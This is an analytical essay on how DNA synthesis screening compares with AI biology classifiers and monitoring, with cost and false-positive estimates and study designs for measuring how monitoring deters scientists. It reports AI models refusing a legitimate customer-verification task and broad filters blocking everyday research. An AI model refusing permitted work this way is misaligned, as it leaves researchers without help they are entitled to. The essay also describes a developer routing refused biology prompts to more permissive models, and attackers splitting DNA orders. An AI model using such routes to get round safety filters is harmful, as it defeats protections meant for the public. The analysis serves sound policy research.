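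Order refusals are generally rare, according to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). But the companies RAND interviewed did not know what the authorities did with their reports. A customer whose order was reported would presumably find it even harder to learn whether anyone still suspected her.

### Why harmless DNA matches

Harmless DNA can match dangerous DNA by chance. Screening software cuts an order into short stretches and looks for each one in the database. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* gives the usual length as 30 to 50 letters and warns that shorter stretches produce more false positives. There are 4^L possible stretches of L letters, so if DNA were random, an order n letters long would match a database of D stretches about this many times:

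chance matches = n × D / 4^L

An order of 1,000 letters checked against a database of a billion stretches would produce about 930 chance matches when L is 15, about one when L is 20, and less than one per million orders when L is 30. The true numbers are higher because real DNA is not random and some software also looks for near matches, but chance should cause few false positives at the lengths in use.

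Shared ancestry is a bigger problem, because a dangerous bacterium has many of the same genes as its harmless relatives. Most of these shared genes do routine jobs such as copying DNA. Suppose a gene in a harmless species differs from the dangerous species' version at 2% of its letters, spread at random. A stretch of 200 letters then has about a 2% chance of being identical in the two species (0.98^200), but a stretch of 50 letters has a 36% chance. Screening shorter stretches makes it harder for an attacker to order a dangerous gene in small pieces, but it also flags more orders from people who study the harmless species.

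One remedy is the "best match" rule, which IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes as the industry's approach. The software compares the order with a public database of known sequences, including harmless ones, and flags it only if the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen. A gene from the harmless relative passes because its closest match is that relative. The rule works less well for a harmless species that nobody has sequenced, because its closest match may be a pathogen. It could also miss a dangerous gene that someone has redesigned so much that it no longer closely resembles the original.

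Companies can also exempt particular sequences. A 2024 US framework let them exempt DNA that comes from a regulated organism but poses no known risk, and they did not have to verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025).

### How many orders are flagged

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) gives the most detailed figures. SecureDNA's developers tested their screening system on more than 67 million base pairs of genes that several companies had made. About 96% of the sequences matched nothing in the hazard database. Of the 4% that did, two-thirds matched only entries that the developers had already checked and marked for removal, so the working system would not have flagged them. Another 0.45% of sequences matched DNA that biotechnology laboratories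 routinely use but that originally came from a regulated organism or a human virus.

SecureDNA flagged 0.91% of the sequences and denied 0.41%. Many of the denials seemed to come from single customers ordering numerous variants of one gene, so the developers estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first-pass denial.

They also report no random false alarms, since every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. However, some came from viruses that can infect people but are less dangerous than the relatives they resemble. A scientist who studies one of these milder viruses might well call the denial a false positive, so the number of false positives depends on whose definition is used, as it does with Anthropic's biology classifier.

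Other tools may give different results. The Common Mechanism, from the non-profit IBBIS, also searches for short stretches of DNA, but a false-positive rate measured on SecureDNA's database can't be applied to it. RAND notes that even companies that follow the same industry protocol keep their own databases and treat flagged sequences differently. One company could therefore question a customer about a gene that another would ship without comment.

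A British analysis that Acelas and colleagues cite estimated that verifying a customer's legitimacy costs £73 per flagged order, or £0.95 when spread over all gene-length orders. If companies run this check only on flagged orders, these costs imply that about 1.3% of orders are flagged, which is roughly in line with SecureDNA's figure of 0.91%.

Both figures are far below the rates at which AI models refused routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. But those tasks were all close to dual-use research, while SecureDNA's sample included orders from all kinds of customers, most of whom probably never work with pathogens. The share for virologists alone could be many times higher.

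### What a flag costs

Screening software is cheap. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) explains that most of the expense of screening comes from human review, which generally requires highly skilled staff. Estimates of the cost of this review vary widely.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost per customer or flagged order |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Legitimacy check, deliberately set high | €100 |
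| British analysis cited by Acelas and colleagues | Legitimacy check | £73 |
| Companies cited by RAND | Legitimacy check | $20 |
| Acelas and colleagues, people only | Search of public records and a decision | $14.04 |
| Acelas and colleagues, best AI model plus a person | Search of public records and a decision | $1.18 |

The last two rows exclude correspondence with the customer, which probably explains part of the gap. In that experiment, two experts took an average of 15.6 minutes to check each of 41 real researchers paired with invented orders. A check took 2.5 minutes when the best AI model gathered the information and a person made the decision. The experts' individual judgements were right 89.0% of the time and the model's 90.2%, but the difference is not meaningful with so few profiles.

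The researchers wanted to test more models, but several, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though the work was meant to keep dangerous DNA away from people who might misuse it.

All these estimates cover the company's costs. Customers pay some of those costs through higher prices, and they also spend time finding documents and waiting. If 1% of orders led to questions that took three hours to answer, customers would spend an average of less than two minutes per order answering them. A virologist who had half of her orders questioned would spend an average of an hour and a half per order, unless the company reused her earlier answers.

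Delays may matter more to a legitimate customer than paperwork. RAND's account of current practice cites *Screening State of Play*, a study of how DNA companies screen orders. RAND reports that most orders clear the software without delay, but that manual review can hold up the rest, and that the uncertainty is worst for urgent or highly customised orders. A laboratory responding to an outbreak would place both kinds of order.

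### Customers who are hard to verify

Reviewers have little reason to bother a customer whose published papers they can find within minutes. Acelas and colleagues warn of longer waits or more scrutiny for people with little public record, including early-career scientists, staff of start-ups that keep their work secret, and researchers at institutions with little web presence. They expect this burden to fall disproportionately on low- and middle-income countries.

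The study's own test illustrates the problem, even though everyone in it had a public record of research. Eight of the 41 researchers had no business, university or government email address. The study's rules say a personal address should raise a flag, but the AI models often failed to raise one for otherwise reputable scientists in China. This was arguably not a real error, because a reviewer who already has a scientist's publications learns very little from her use of a free email service.

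Strict checks can also miss an impostor. In a small side test, the researchers gave the AI models a fake customer whose company had almost the same web address as a real Belgian biotechnology firm. Eight of the ten setups confused the two and cleared the fake company based on the real one's record, although they caught most of the other warning signs. A well-prepared attacker may therefore appear more legitimate than an honest student.

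### From voluntary guidance to binding rules

For most of its history, DNA screening has been voluntary. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended that companies selling double-stranded DNA check sequences and customers and follow up on any concerns, but it let them choose how, according to *Safety by design*. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which five companies founded in 2009, wrote a more detailed protocol. Its members screened orders longer than 200 base pairs, according to *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017). Companies joining the consortium must show that they can screen orders, but the consortium does not test them again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

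EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the health department widened its definition of a sequence of concern in 2023 and extended its advice to makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under the 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from OSTP, the White House science office, scientists with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screened orders. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

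The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life scientists will have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and have every order of 50 letters or more checked by a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It replaces a system that relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

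Elsewhere the rules are looser. Britain's DSIT published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which was still a draft in July 2026. At that point, according to Acelas and colleagues, no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers. Many companies had to do some screening anyway, because over 50 countries have export controls that cover dangerous sequences, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American laboratories.

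### Do customers change what they order?

Direct evidence of the burden on legitimate customers is hard to find, even though companies have screened DNA orders for well over a decade. RAND's analysis comes closest. It counts "research loss" as a cost of screening, meaning the value of legitimate research that is delayed, altered, abandoned or moved out of the EU because of screening. That would include any chilling effect, along with losses from ordinary delays and refusals.

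But RAND did not observe any of this. It based its estimates of lost research on simplified assumptions and on what stakeholders said, and its description of the people it interviewed mentions only one university researcher who buys DNA. This matters because lost research may be a large part of the total cost. RAND estimates that compulsory screening would bring net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year, with €6 of benefit for every €1 spent. If both figures define cost in the same way, screening would cost around €0.9 billion a year. If each flagged order cost €100, there would have to be nine million a year to reach that sum, far more than SecureDNA's test would suggest. Most of the cost must therefore come from other compliance work or from lost research.

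RAND is more worried about customers switching suppliers. Companies that screen thoroughly may charge more or deliver later than those that don't, which gives customers some reason to leave. They have many other suppliers to choose from. An IBBIS map lists about 1,000 DNA companies in 81 countries, of which only 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. The practices of the rest are mostly unknown. But a customer who switches may simply have found a lower price, and RAND doesn't count how many have switched because of screening.

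Some scientists want more screening. In June 2026, life-science researchers, among others, signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). People who sign open letters are not typical customers, though most scientists working on listed pathogens also accepted regulation. Better evidence may come from a survey for users of synthetic DNA, which DSIT and RAND Europe have drawn up for the British government.

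The new American policy could make customers more cautious. NTI says that verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. If screeners report every flagged order, the virologist's name could reach the FBI several times a year because of routine vaccine work. Nearly all the reports would concern innocent people, since very few buyers are malicious. She might get used to this, or she might choose a virus that isn't on the list. NIST has not yet standardised the reporting procedures, and it is much too early to observe any effect.

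The penalties are severe, but an ordinary customer can easily avoid them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against everyone there. But ordering a flagged gene from a certified supplier is not a violation. Fear of the penalties is more likely to affect administrators, who may stop scientists from using a small or foreign supplier whose status is unclear. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to create an enormous amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

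### An order is not a prompt

Screening works better for DNA orders than for AI prompts partly because an order specifies an exact sequence. Two virologists who want the same gene send the same sequence, and software can compare it with a list of dangerous sequences. If they ask an AI system the same question, they will word it differently, and its meaning may depend on the rest of the conversation. An honest customer also can't make an order vaguer, as she might a prompt, because the resulting gene would be useless. But an attacker can disguise an order by buying short pieces from several companies and joining them, as Esvelt has warned.

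A DNA company also knows more about its customer. It has an account, a payment method and a shipping address, and it can look up her publications. The maker of an AI assistant may have only a personal email address and a credit card.

Human review is practical for DNA because few orders are flagged and a gene takes days to make, so a 15-minute check may not delay delivery. If a scientist sends an AI system 100 messages a day and its classifier flags five, checking those five by hand at the speed of Acelas and colleagues' experts would take 78 minutes and cost about $70 a day for that one scientist. Some of her answers would also arrive a quarter of an hour late. AI companies therefore let software decide, and a person reviews the flagged messages later, if at all. Verifying her once and then trusting her with many questions would cost much less, and Acelas and colleagues suggest that their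 method could help control access to AI models with biological capabilities.

AI companies can only partly copy how DNA companies handle flagged orders. When a DNA company flags an order, it asks the customer about it and usually fills the order. The question is useful because a reviewer can check the reply against a grant, a publication or a biosafety approval. An AI system could also ask a scientist why she wants to know about vaccine strains, but anyone can type a good answer. Asking would help the scientist only if the AI company could check her reply against similar records.

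AI companies can more easily copy the practice of removing harmless matches from the list, because it requires no knowledge of the customer. SecureDNA's developers eliminated about two-thirds of the sequences with a match by checking their database before using it. An AI company can run its classifier on a large sample of ordinary research questions and retrain it where it flags harmless ones, which is roughly what Anthropic did for everyday biology in August. The method works less well on prompts, because whether a sentence about a toxin is harmless can depend on the conversation, while a harmless stretch of DNA usually remains harmless from one order to the next.

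Secrecy about screening can deter legitimate users of both DNA synthesis and AI. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA screening, hopes to see by 2030. Its goals include "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let an order through, and keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. There are numerical targets for how many companies screen and how well they do it (80% and 90%), but none for the effect on legitimate customers. By Schauer's reasoning, ambiguity also makes honest people hold back more, because they can't tell where the line is. A DNA customer who is unsure can send proof of legitimacy with the order, as ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages, but a virologist with a personal AI account has nowhere to send such proof.

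## How could the effect of AI monitoring on research be measured?

The chilling effect of AI monitoring on research is the number of questions that legitimate researchers would ask an AI system without monitoring, minus the number they ask with it:

chilling effect = Q0 − Q1

Q0 is the number of questions asked without monitoring, and Q1 is the number asked with it. Blocking has to stay the same in both cases. Without monitoring, the classifier would still send a virologist's question to a weaker model, but nobody would store it, read it or flag her account. A blocked question still counts towards Q1 because she asked it.

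Both numbers also depend on which systems the study includes. If the virologist switches to a rival company's model out of fear, the original company receives one fewer question, but the research may not suffer. A good study would therefore report one figure for the monitored system and another for all the tools scientists use.

Counting refusals doesn't measure how many questions monitoring deters, and it can mislead. Suppose a group of virologists would send an AI 1,000 sensitive questions a month without monitoring, and its filter would refuse 400 of them. With monitoring, they hold back 400 questions, mostly those most likely to cause trouble. The filter refuses 180 of the remaining 600, so refusals fall by more than half because the virologists are asking fewer questions.

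A company can measure Q1 for its own system from its logs, but nobody can observe Q0. Penney quotes several legal scholars who thought this made chilling effects nearly impossible to measure. Schauer himself called the theory's assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable". Researchers therefore usually estimate Q0 from people, topics or periods that monitoring affects less.

### Comparing sensitive questions with ordinary ones

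A company could make such an estimate from its own logs using difference-in-differences. It would count researchers' questions on sensitive topics, such as virology, before and after a change in monitoring. It would do the same for comparison questions that nobody fears asking, such as how to choose a statistical test:

effect = (sensitive after − sensitive before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

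Suppose sensitive questions fall from 100 a week to 80, while comparison questions fall from 100 to 95. The estimated effect of the change is (80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 questions a week. The drop in comparison questions suggests that five of the 20 missing sensitive questions would have disappeared anyway, perhaps because of a holiday.

This comparison works only if both kinds of question would have followed the same trend without the change. Using the same researchers for both helps, because a virologist on holiday asks fewer questions of every kind. But an outbreak could cause a surge in virology questions without affecting statistics questions. The company should check that the two series moved together for several months before the change.

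Rewording can distort the result badly. Suppose five of the 95 comparison questions are virology questions that scientists have disguised. Then scientists are still asking 85 sensitive questions, and genuine comparison questions have fallen to 90. The correct calculation is (85 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −5, so the original estimate of −15 was three times the correct figure. Checking a sample of the comparison questions by hand might catch some disguised ones, but more people would then read scientists' conversations.

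Retries cause the opposite error by inflating the count. A scientist who edits a blocked question and sends it four more times adds five sensitive questions to the log, though she wanted one answer. AI agents make this worse because one task can generate hundreds of requests. Counting how many researchers raise a sensitive topic each week, or how many separate conversations begin with one, would be more reliable.

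An AI company can't tell from its logs which users are legitimate, but if only a few users in a million are malicious, including them barely changes the totals. The company does need to identify which users are scientists. Anthropic already verifies the principal investigators on its subsidised plan for academic and non-profit laboratories, and they can then add their staff. Those scientists would be a convenient group to study, although the plan limits biologists and chemists to Opus models.

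Even a correct estimate of −15 wouldn't show that fear caused the drop, because some researchers may have stopped asking after the filter kept refusing them. A fall among researchers whom the classifier has never flagged would be better evidence of fear, since the filter hasn't blocked them. Even so, some of them may have stopped because colleagues told them not to bother asking.

### What the events of 2026 could reveal

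Anthropic changed its filters, its storage rules and what it told the public at different times in 2026. In principle, each change is a natural experiment.

| Event | Change in blocking | Change in monitoring | What else could affect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June: Fable 5 launches | Near-total block on biology | 30-day storage for businesses that previously had none | A much more capable model |
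| 12 June to 1 July: Fable 5 unavailable | No Fable 5 to block anyone | No Fable 5 to monitor anyone | Export controls, limits on a rival model |
| 7 August: narrower biology filter | Far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions | None | Summer holidays, subsidised plans for scientists |
| 10 September: misuse report | None announced that day | No new rules, but news of bans | Fable 5.1, a researcher's resignation, the new academic year |

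The effect of monitoring is hard to isolate at the launch of Claude Fable 5 because the new model, the broad filters and the 30-day storage rule all arrived together, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. But the storage rule left consumer plans unchanged, according to the Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*. Researchers could therefore compare scientists at organisations that lost their no-storage terms with scientists on consumer plans, since both groups met the same filters on the same day.

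That comparison has two serious problems. Some employers, including Microsoft, restricted the model because of the rule, so their staff may have stopped using it because they were told to rather than out of fear. The experiment also lasted only three days. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

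The suspension of Fable 5 might show how easily scientists switch models. Everyone lost access regardless of what they had asked, so fear of being flagged can't explain which models they used next. If most virologists moved to Opus within a day, a later fall in their Fable 5 questions might only mean that they had switched models again. The main rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was not a stable alternative, though, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

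The return of Fable 5 on 1 July is also hard to interpret. Anthropic had added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, so security engineers were blocked more often than before. Many subscribers could use the model for up to half their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic had also launched a research application on 30 June, described in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). The number of questions from scientists could have risen because of the new application and then fallen because of the price.

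The August change is useful for measuring the response to blocking because Anthropic narrowed the filter but announced no change to storage or review. If questions about lab results rose afterwards, the fallbacks had probably been keeping people away. Virology questions can serve as a comparison because the new filter still generally catches them. A rise in those questions would suggest that scientists had overestimated how much the filter had loosened, or had decided to try again.

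However, many users may have heard about the 85% drop in biology interventions more than three weeks late, because Anthropic repeated the news when it released Fable 5.1, as Axios reported on 1 September. The subsidised plans for scientists were also bringing in new users around this time, so an analysis should include only accounts already active in July.

The misuse report of 10 September is the best of these events for measuring fear. The public learned from it that Anthropic had banned working scientists without claiming that they meant harm, while the filter presumably worked as it had the day before. If the number of virology and toxicology questions then fell relative to other laboratory questions, blocking would be unlikely to explain the drop.

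Other explanations would remain. Fable 5.1 had come out only nine days earlier, which leaves a very short period for comparison, and it had typical costs about 25% lower, fewer cybersecurity interventions and an option for eligible customers to use it without storage. WDBO noted that the report came two days after an Anthropic researcher announced he was resigning over safety concerns. Some users may have left in protest, but they should have stopped asking about statistics as well as viruses, so the comparison questions would largely correct for that. The analysis would also have to exclude the banned accounts, since their owners did not choose to stop.

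One of the report's own cases shows how researchers who switch to another model can appear to have stopped asking about a topic. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer built a system to send more permissive models the biology prompts that Claude would refuse. The developer's test of the system failed if any such prompt reached Claude. In Anthropic's logs, those scientists would have seemed to lose interest in sensitive topics while they went on asking other models about them.

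A cleaner experiment may be starting now, as Anthropic replaces its temporary no-storage option with a system that keeps monitoring data on the customer's own servers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software can do all of the company's review under this system, and none of its options changes how the model behaves.

Because Anthropic is introducing this system in phases, researchers could compare institutions that get it early with similar ones that are still waiting for it. Both groups would have the same filter, so any difference in the sensitive questions their scientists ask would reflect who stores and reads those questions. However, institutions that ask for the system early may have unusually cautious staff, and many scientists will never learn that their employer has switched. The new system could also frighten some scientists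 more, because flags go to the customer's own reviewers, and a virologist who worries about her university would probably prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read her question.

### Telling users different things

A company could randomly assign scientists to see different notices about monitoring and count the sensitive questions each group asks. One group might read that the company deletes conversations after 30 days unless they are flagged, and another that approved staff can open flagged conversations. Since everyone uses the same model with the same filter, any difference beyond chance must come from the notices.

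The estimate is simply the average number of sensitive questions in one group minus the average in the other. The difficulty is that scientists vary a great deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. If the average scientist asks ten sensitive questions a month with a standard deviation of 15, detecting a fall of one question takes 16 × 225 / 1 = 3,600 scientists in each group. A large AI company could find that many, but a single university probably could not.

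Notices can also create the caution that researchers use them to measure. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a small study in which people used a chatbot with a panel that warned them about private information. Seven said that taking part had made them think more about privacy or be more careful. One had "never really thought of it before". So even a notice that only reassures people about storage could make them more anxious by raising the subject.

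The comparison group should also see a notice of the same length, but on a neutral topic such as how to export a conversation. Even then, the experiment measures only the effect of reminding people about monitoring. A virologist who had already stopped asking sensitive questions because of monitoring would ask none in either group, so the experiment would not detect the effect on her.

All the notices would have to be true, so a company couldn't tell some users that nobody reads their conversations if somebody might. It could instead randomise the policy itself, for example by giving half the volunteers a shorter storage period and telling them so.

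### Letting scientists admit it

Researchers can use surveys to ask scientists about their reasons, which logs don't contain. But a scientist who is afraid of seeming suspicious may not want to tell a stranger that she avoided asking an AI about toxins.

A list experiment gives respondents some privacy. Researchers randomly divide them into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I used an AI system to edit a manuscript" and "I checked an AI system's answer against a textbook". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I decided not to ask an AI system a work question because of who might read it". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

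If respondents report an average of 1.9 true statements in the group given four and 2.1 in the group given five, then about 20% have held back a question. Nobody can identify them unless they report that all five statements are true, so the harmless statements should include one that is true of few people.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of about one statement, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points, so an estimate of 20% would mean the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. If 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be about 2.5 points. The National Academies' earlier survey on dual-use research drew 1,570 replies, and a list experiment of that size would still have a margin of about ten points. Such an experiment could show whether holding back is common, but not whether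 it has risen from 5% to 8%.

A list experiment also can't count questions or show what happened to them. For that, researchers would need a panel of scientists to keep a short diary. Whenever a work question came up that an AI system might answer, the scientists would note whether they asked it unchanged, reworded it, took it to another tool, asked a colleague or dropped it, and why. Of these designs, only the diary both covers every tool a scientist uses and distinguishes fear from annoyance. However, keeping the diary may change behaviour, as the privacy panel did, and the most frightened scientists may refuse to join.

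The panel could include an experiment that comes closer to observing Q0. The university would run two versions of one open-weight model, with the same filter on both. Half the scientists would use a version whose conversations an outside company stores and may review. The other half would use a version on the university's own computers that keeps only a count of topics. Both groups would get the same answers and refusals, so if the second group asked sensitive questions more often, monitoring would be the likely reason. The result might not carry over to a better commercial model, since scientists would have more to gain from asking it.

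### Looking for the effect in papers and grants

The most important question is whether monitoring changes what scientists study, and publication and grant records are the obvious source of evidence. Researchers could count new grant applications or papers before and after June 2026, then compare the change in topics that the filters restrict, such as virology, with the change in similar topics that they don't restrict.

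Any effect is likely to be small and slow to appear. Suppose one virologist in ten fears monitoring and drops one project in ten because of it. The number of virology projects would then fall by 1%, which a single new funding programme could hide. A project that a scientist abandoned in the summer of 2026 might not have produced a paper until 2028. Grant applications would show a change sooner, but public databases mostly list the successful ones.

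AI also affects the comparison topics. If it helps botanists write more papers while virologists get refusals, the number of virology papers will fall relative to botany even if no virologist is afraid of being monitored. Publication records therefore can't distinguish a chilling effect from the effect of refusals. They would be more useful for following up an effect that a survey or experiment had already found.

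### How large a test of the filter has to be

Because the definition holds blocking constant, researchers also need to know how much blocking there is, and outsiders can measure some of it. When Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 on medical questions through their own software, they recorded 1,945 refusals, and the system identified Fable 5, not a fallback model, as the source of every one. Scientists who use Anthropic's app usually get a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal, so researchers should analyse them separately from scientists who use their own software.

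A test that finds no refusals does not prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. So if a filter refuses none of 300 harmless questions, one can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. A single refusal raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

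*BioFirewall* shows how easily such a figure can mislead. Its system screens plans for editing the human genome, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans were independent, this result would put the false-refusal rate below 1.03%. But 280 of them were the same plan to disable a single gene, with a different gene name each time. Another seven differed only in how much DNA they deleted, and the last was for a mouse model of disease.

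A filter that accepts a plan for one gene will usually accept the same plan for another, so the extra 279 versions add little information. Counting the three templates instead of the 288 plans raises the limit to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63.2%. The developers report both figures and claim no guarantee for real use. The 1.03% figure is slightly above their 1% target, and adding eleven more gene names to the same template would have met the target without making the system any safer for researchers. The developers also found and fixed two ways in which a plan's wording could cause a false refusal, which testing the 288 plans had not revealed.

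Real questions are also related to each other, because one scientist tends to ask about the same subject repeatedly. If m questions come from each scientist and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the effective number of independent questions is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose 30 scientists each supply ten questions, and the correlation within each scientist's set is 0.5. The 300 questions are then about as informative as 55 independent ones. If the AI system refused none of them, the upper limit on the refusal rate would be about 5.5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent questions. Collecting one question from each of 300 scientists is therefore much better. The scientists should take the questions from their work before trying them on an AI system, since those who have already run into the filter may have learned to avoid the wording that triggers it.

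### Who holds the logs

Only the AI companies can count questions across all their users, but Anthropic normally deletes business customers' Fable conversations after 30 days, so most of those from June and August should no longer exist. Most of the remaining conversations were flagged, so they can't be used to find out whether people had stopped asking. Unless the company kept weekly counts by topic, nobody can now reconstruct how these customers responded to the launch.

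Keeping every conversation for longer would solve that problem, but it would also make the monitoring more intrusive. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. Scientists would have good reason to object if they learned that a university team was reading their prompts to study the fear of being monitored.

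Outside researchers could write the analysis in advance and have the company run it on its own systems before it deletes the data, so they would not need to see the prompts. An automated system would sort each conversation by topic, and the researchers would receive only weekly totals. The company could withhold any total that covers fewer than, say, 20 people and add a small random number to the rest, so that no one could work out whether a particular virologist was included. A random error of two or three people hardly matters in a total of 2,000, but it could hide a real change in a total of 20, so very small fields would remain hard to study.

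The outside researchers would still have to trust the company's sorting of questions by topic. They could test it by sending questions whose topics they already knew, through ordinary accounts that the company couldn't link to them. A company might also decline to release an embarrassing result, so the agreement should let the researchers publish whatever they find.

Under Anthropic's new system for businesses, a qualifying university could store its scientists' activity in its own cloud account and count how often each topic comes up there, without sending anything more to Anthropic. The university would need strict rules to stop department heads and security staff from seeing the data, or the study would give scientists a new reason to be cautious.

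Companies could also publish figures that make outside research easier. Anthropic already publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for data. It could add these for each broad field, such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

- the number of users and conversations, and the share that the classifier flagged
- how many flagged conversations a person read, and how many of those flags the reviewer thought were mistaken
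- warnings, bans and successful appeals under the rules on weapons
- the exact date of every change to the filters, the storage rules or the notices users see

The dates may be the most valuable item, because every before-and-after comparison depends on them. The figures would have to separate verified scientists from everyone else, or everyday health questions would again obscure those from professional biology. Publishing the figures a few months late would make it harder for attackers to use them to check whether a new trick was working.

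### A minimum study

One company and one large university with a medical school could run a useful study in about five months. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent for most of its parts. It combined an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, designed to protect privacy, with a survey of over 4,000 users and a randomised trial in which close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The same combination would suit a study of chilling effects.

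The university would recruit 600 scientists, most of them in fields that the filter restricts, and an ethics board would approve the plan. Everyone would use the same model through a university account. For the first two months, the company would count each person's sensitive questions, other questions and flags, and record the counts under a code. Someone outside both institutions would hold the list that matches codes to names, so the university would not learn what any scientist had asked.

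The researchers would then randomly assign whole laboratories to one of two notices, because colleagues in the same laboratory talk to each other. Half the laboratories would see an accurate description of what the company stores and who may read it. The other half would see a neutral notice of the same length. The company would leave the filter unchanged and keep counting for two more months. Afterwards, everyone would complete a list experiment and keep a week-long diary that includes questions they took to other tools. Scientists who had seen the neutral notice would then receive the full description.

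The main result would be the change in sensitive questions in the group that had read about monitoring, minus the change in the other group. Ordinary questions would serve as a check. If only sensitive questions fell in the first group, fear of monitoring would be the most likely cause. If ordinary questions fell too, the notice had probably put people off the assistant altogether. The diary would help show whether participants had taken the missing questions to another model.

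A study this size could detect only a large effect. Suppose, as before, that scientists ask an average of ten sensitive questions a month, with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that the counts from the first two months explain about half the variation between people, and that colleagues behave somewhat alike. With 300 scientists in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 30% in these questions. Detecting a fall of 10% would take more than 5,000 scientists, so the company would have to repeat the study at eight or nine universities.

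## What would lessen the burden, and at what cost in protection?

Until somebody runs a study of that size, AI companies have to decide how strictly to screen without knowing how much research they lose. The decision still has a simple structure. Over a year, screening is worth its cost if

m × H × s > L

where m is the chance that someone would otherwise use the AI system to help carry out an attack, H is the harm the attack would do, s is the chance that screening would stop it, and L is the value of the research lost to refusals, delays and fear.

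Suppose the yearly chance of an attack (m) is one in 10,000, the attack would kill a million people, and screening reduces that chance by 30% (s). Screening then saves an average of 30 lives a year. Suppose it also denies scientists the AI system's help, which delays a vaccine by one week, and that the vaccine saves 10,000 lives a year. The delay leads to about 190 deaths, so screening does more harm than good. If m were one in 1,000, screening would save an average of 300 lives a year and would be worthwhile.

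These figures are invented, and no good estimates exist. No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, so nobody can estimate m from past cases. The value of s depends partly on what else an attacker could use, and few records of L exist. Careful people using the same formula can therefore reach results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Their positions may also affect their guesses. A company may lean toward caution because the public would blame it if its model helped cause an epidemic, but hardly anyone would blame it for a vaccine that arrived a week late. A virologist may lean the other way because she runs into refusals every day and has probably never met an attacker.

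In practice, companies mostly choose between a broad filter and a narrower one, so they should compare the extra protection with the extra loss:

m × H × (s with broad filter − s with narrow filter) > L with broad filter − L with narrow filter

If m is one in 10,000, a broad filter that stops 30% of attacks would save only two more lives a year than a narrow one that stops 28%. The broad filter would be worthwhile only if it blocked very little additional research.

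### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's argument depends mainly on the size of H and does not require an attack to be likely. The company expected its launch filter for Fable 5 to frustrate legitimate users but accepted this because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, made a similar argument on an older page, saying that biological risk deserves priority because the consequences would be severe and AI assistance is becoming more plausible.

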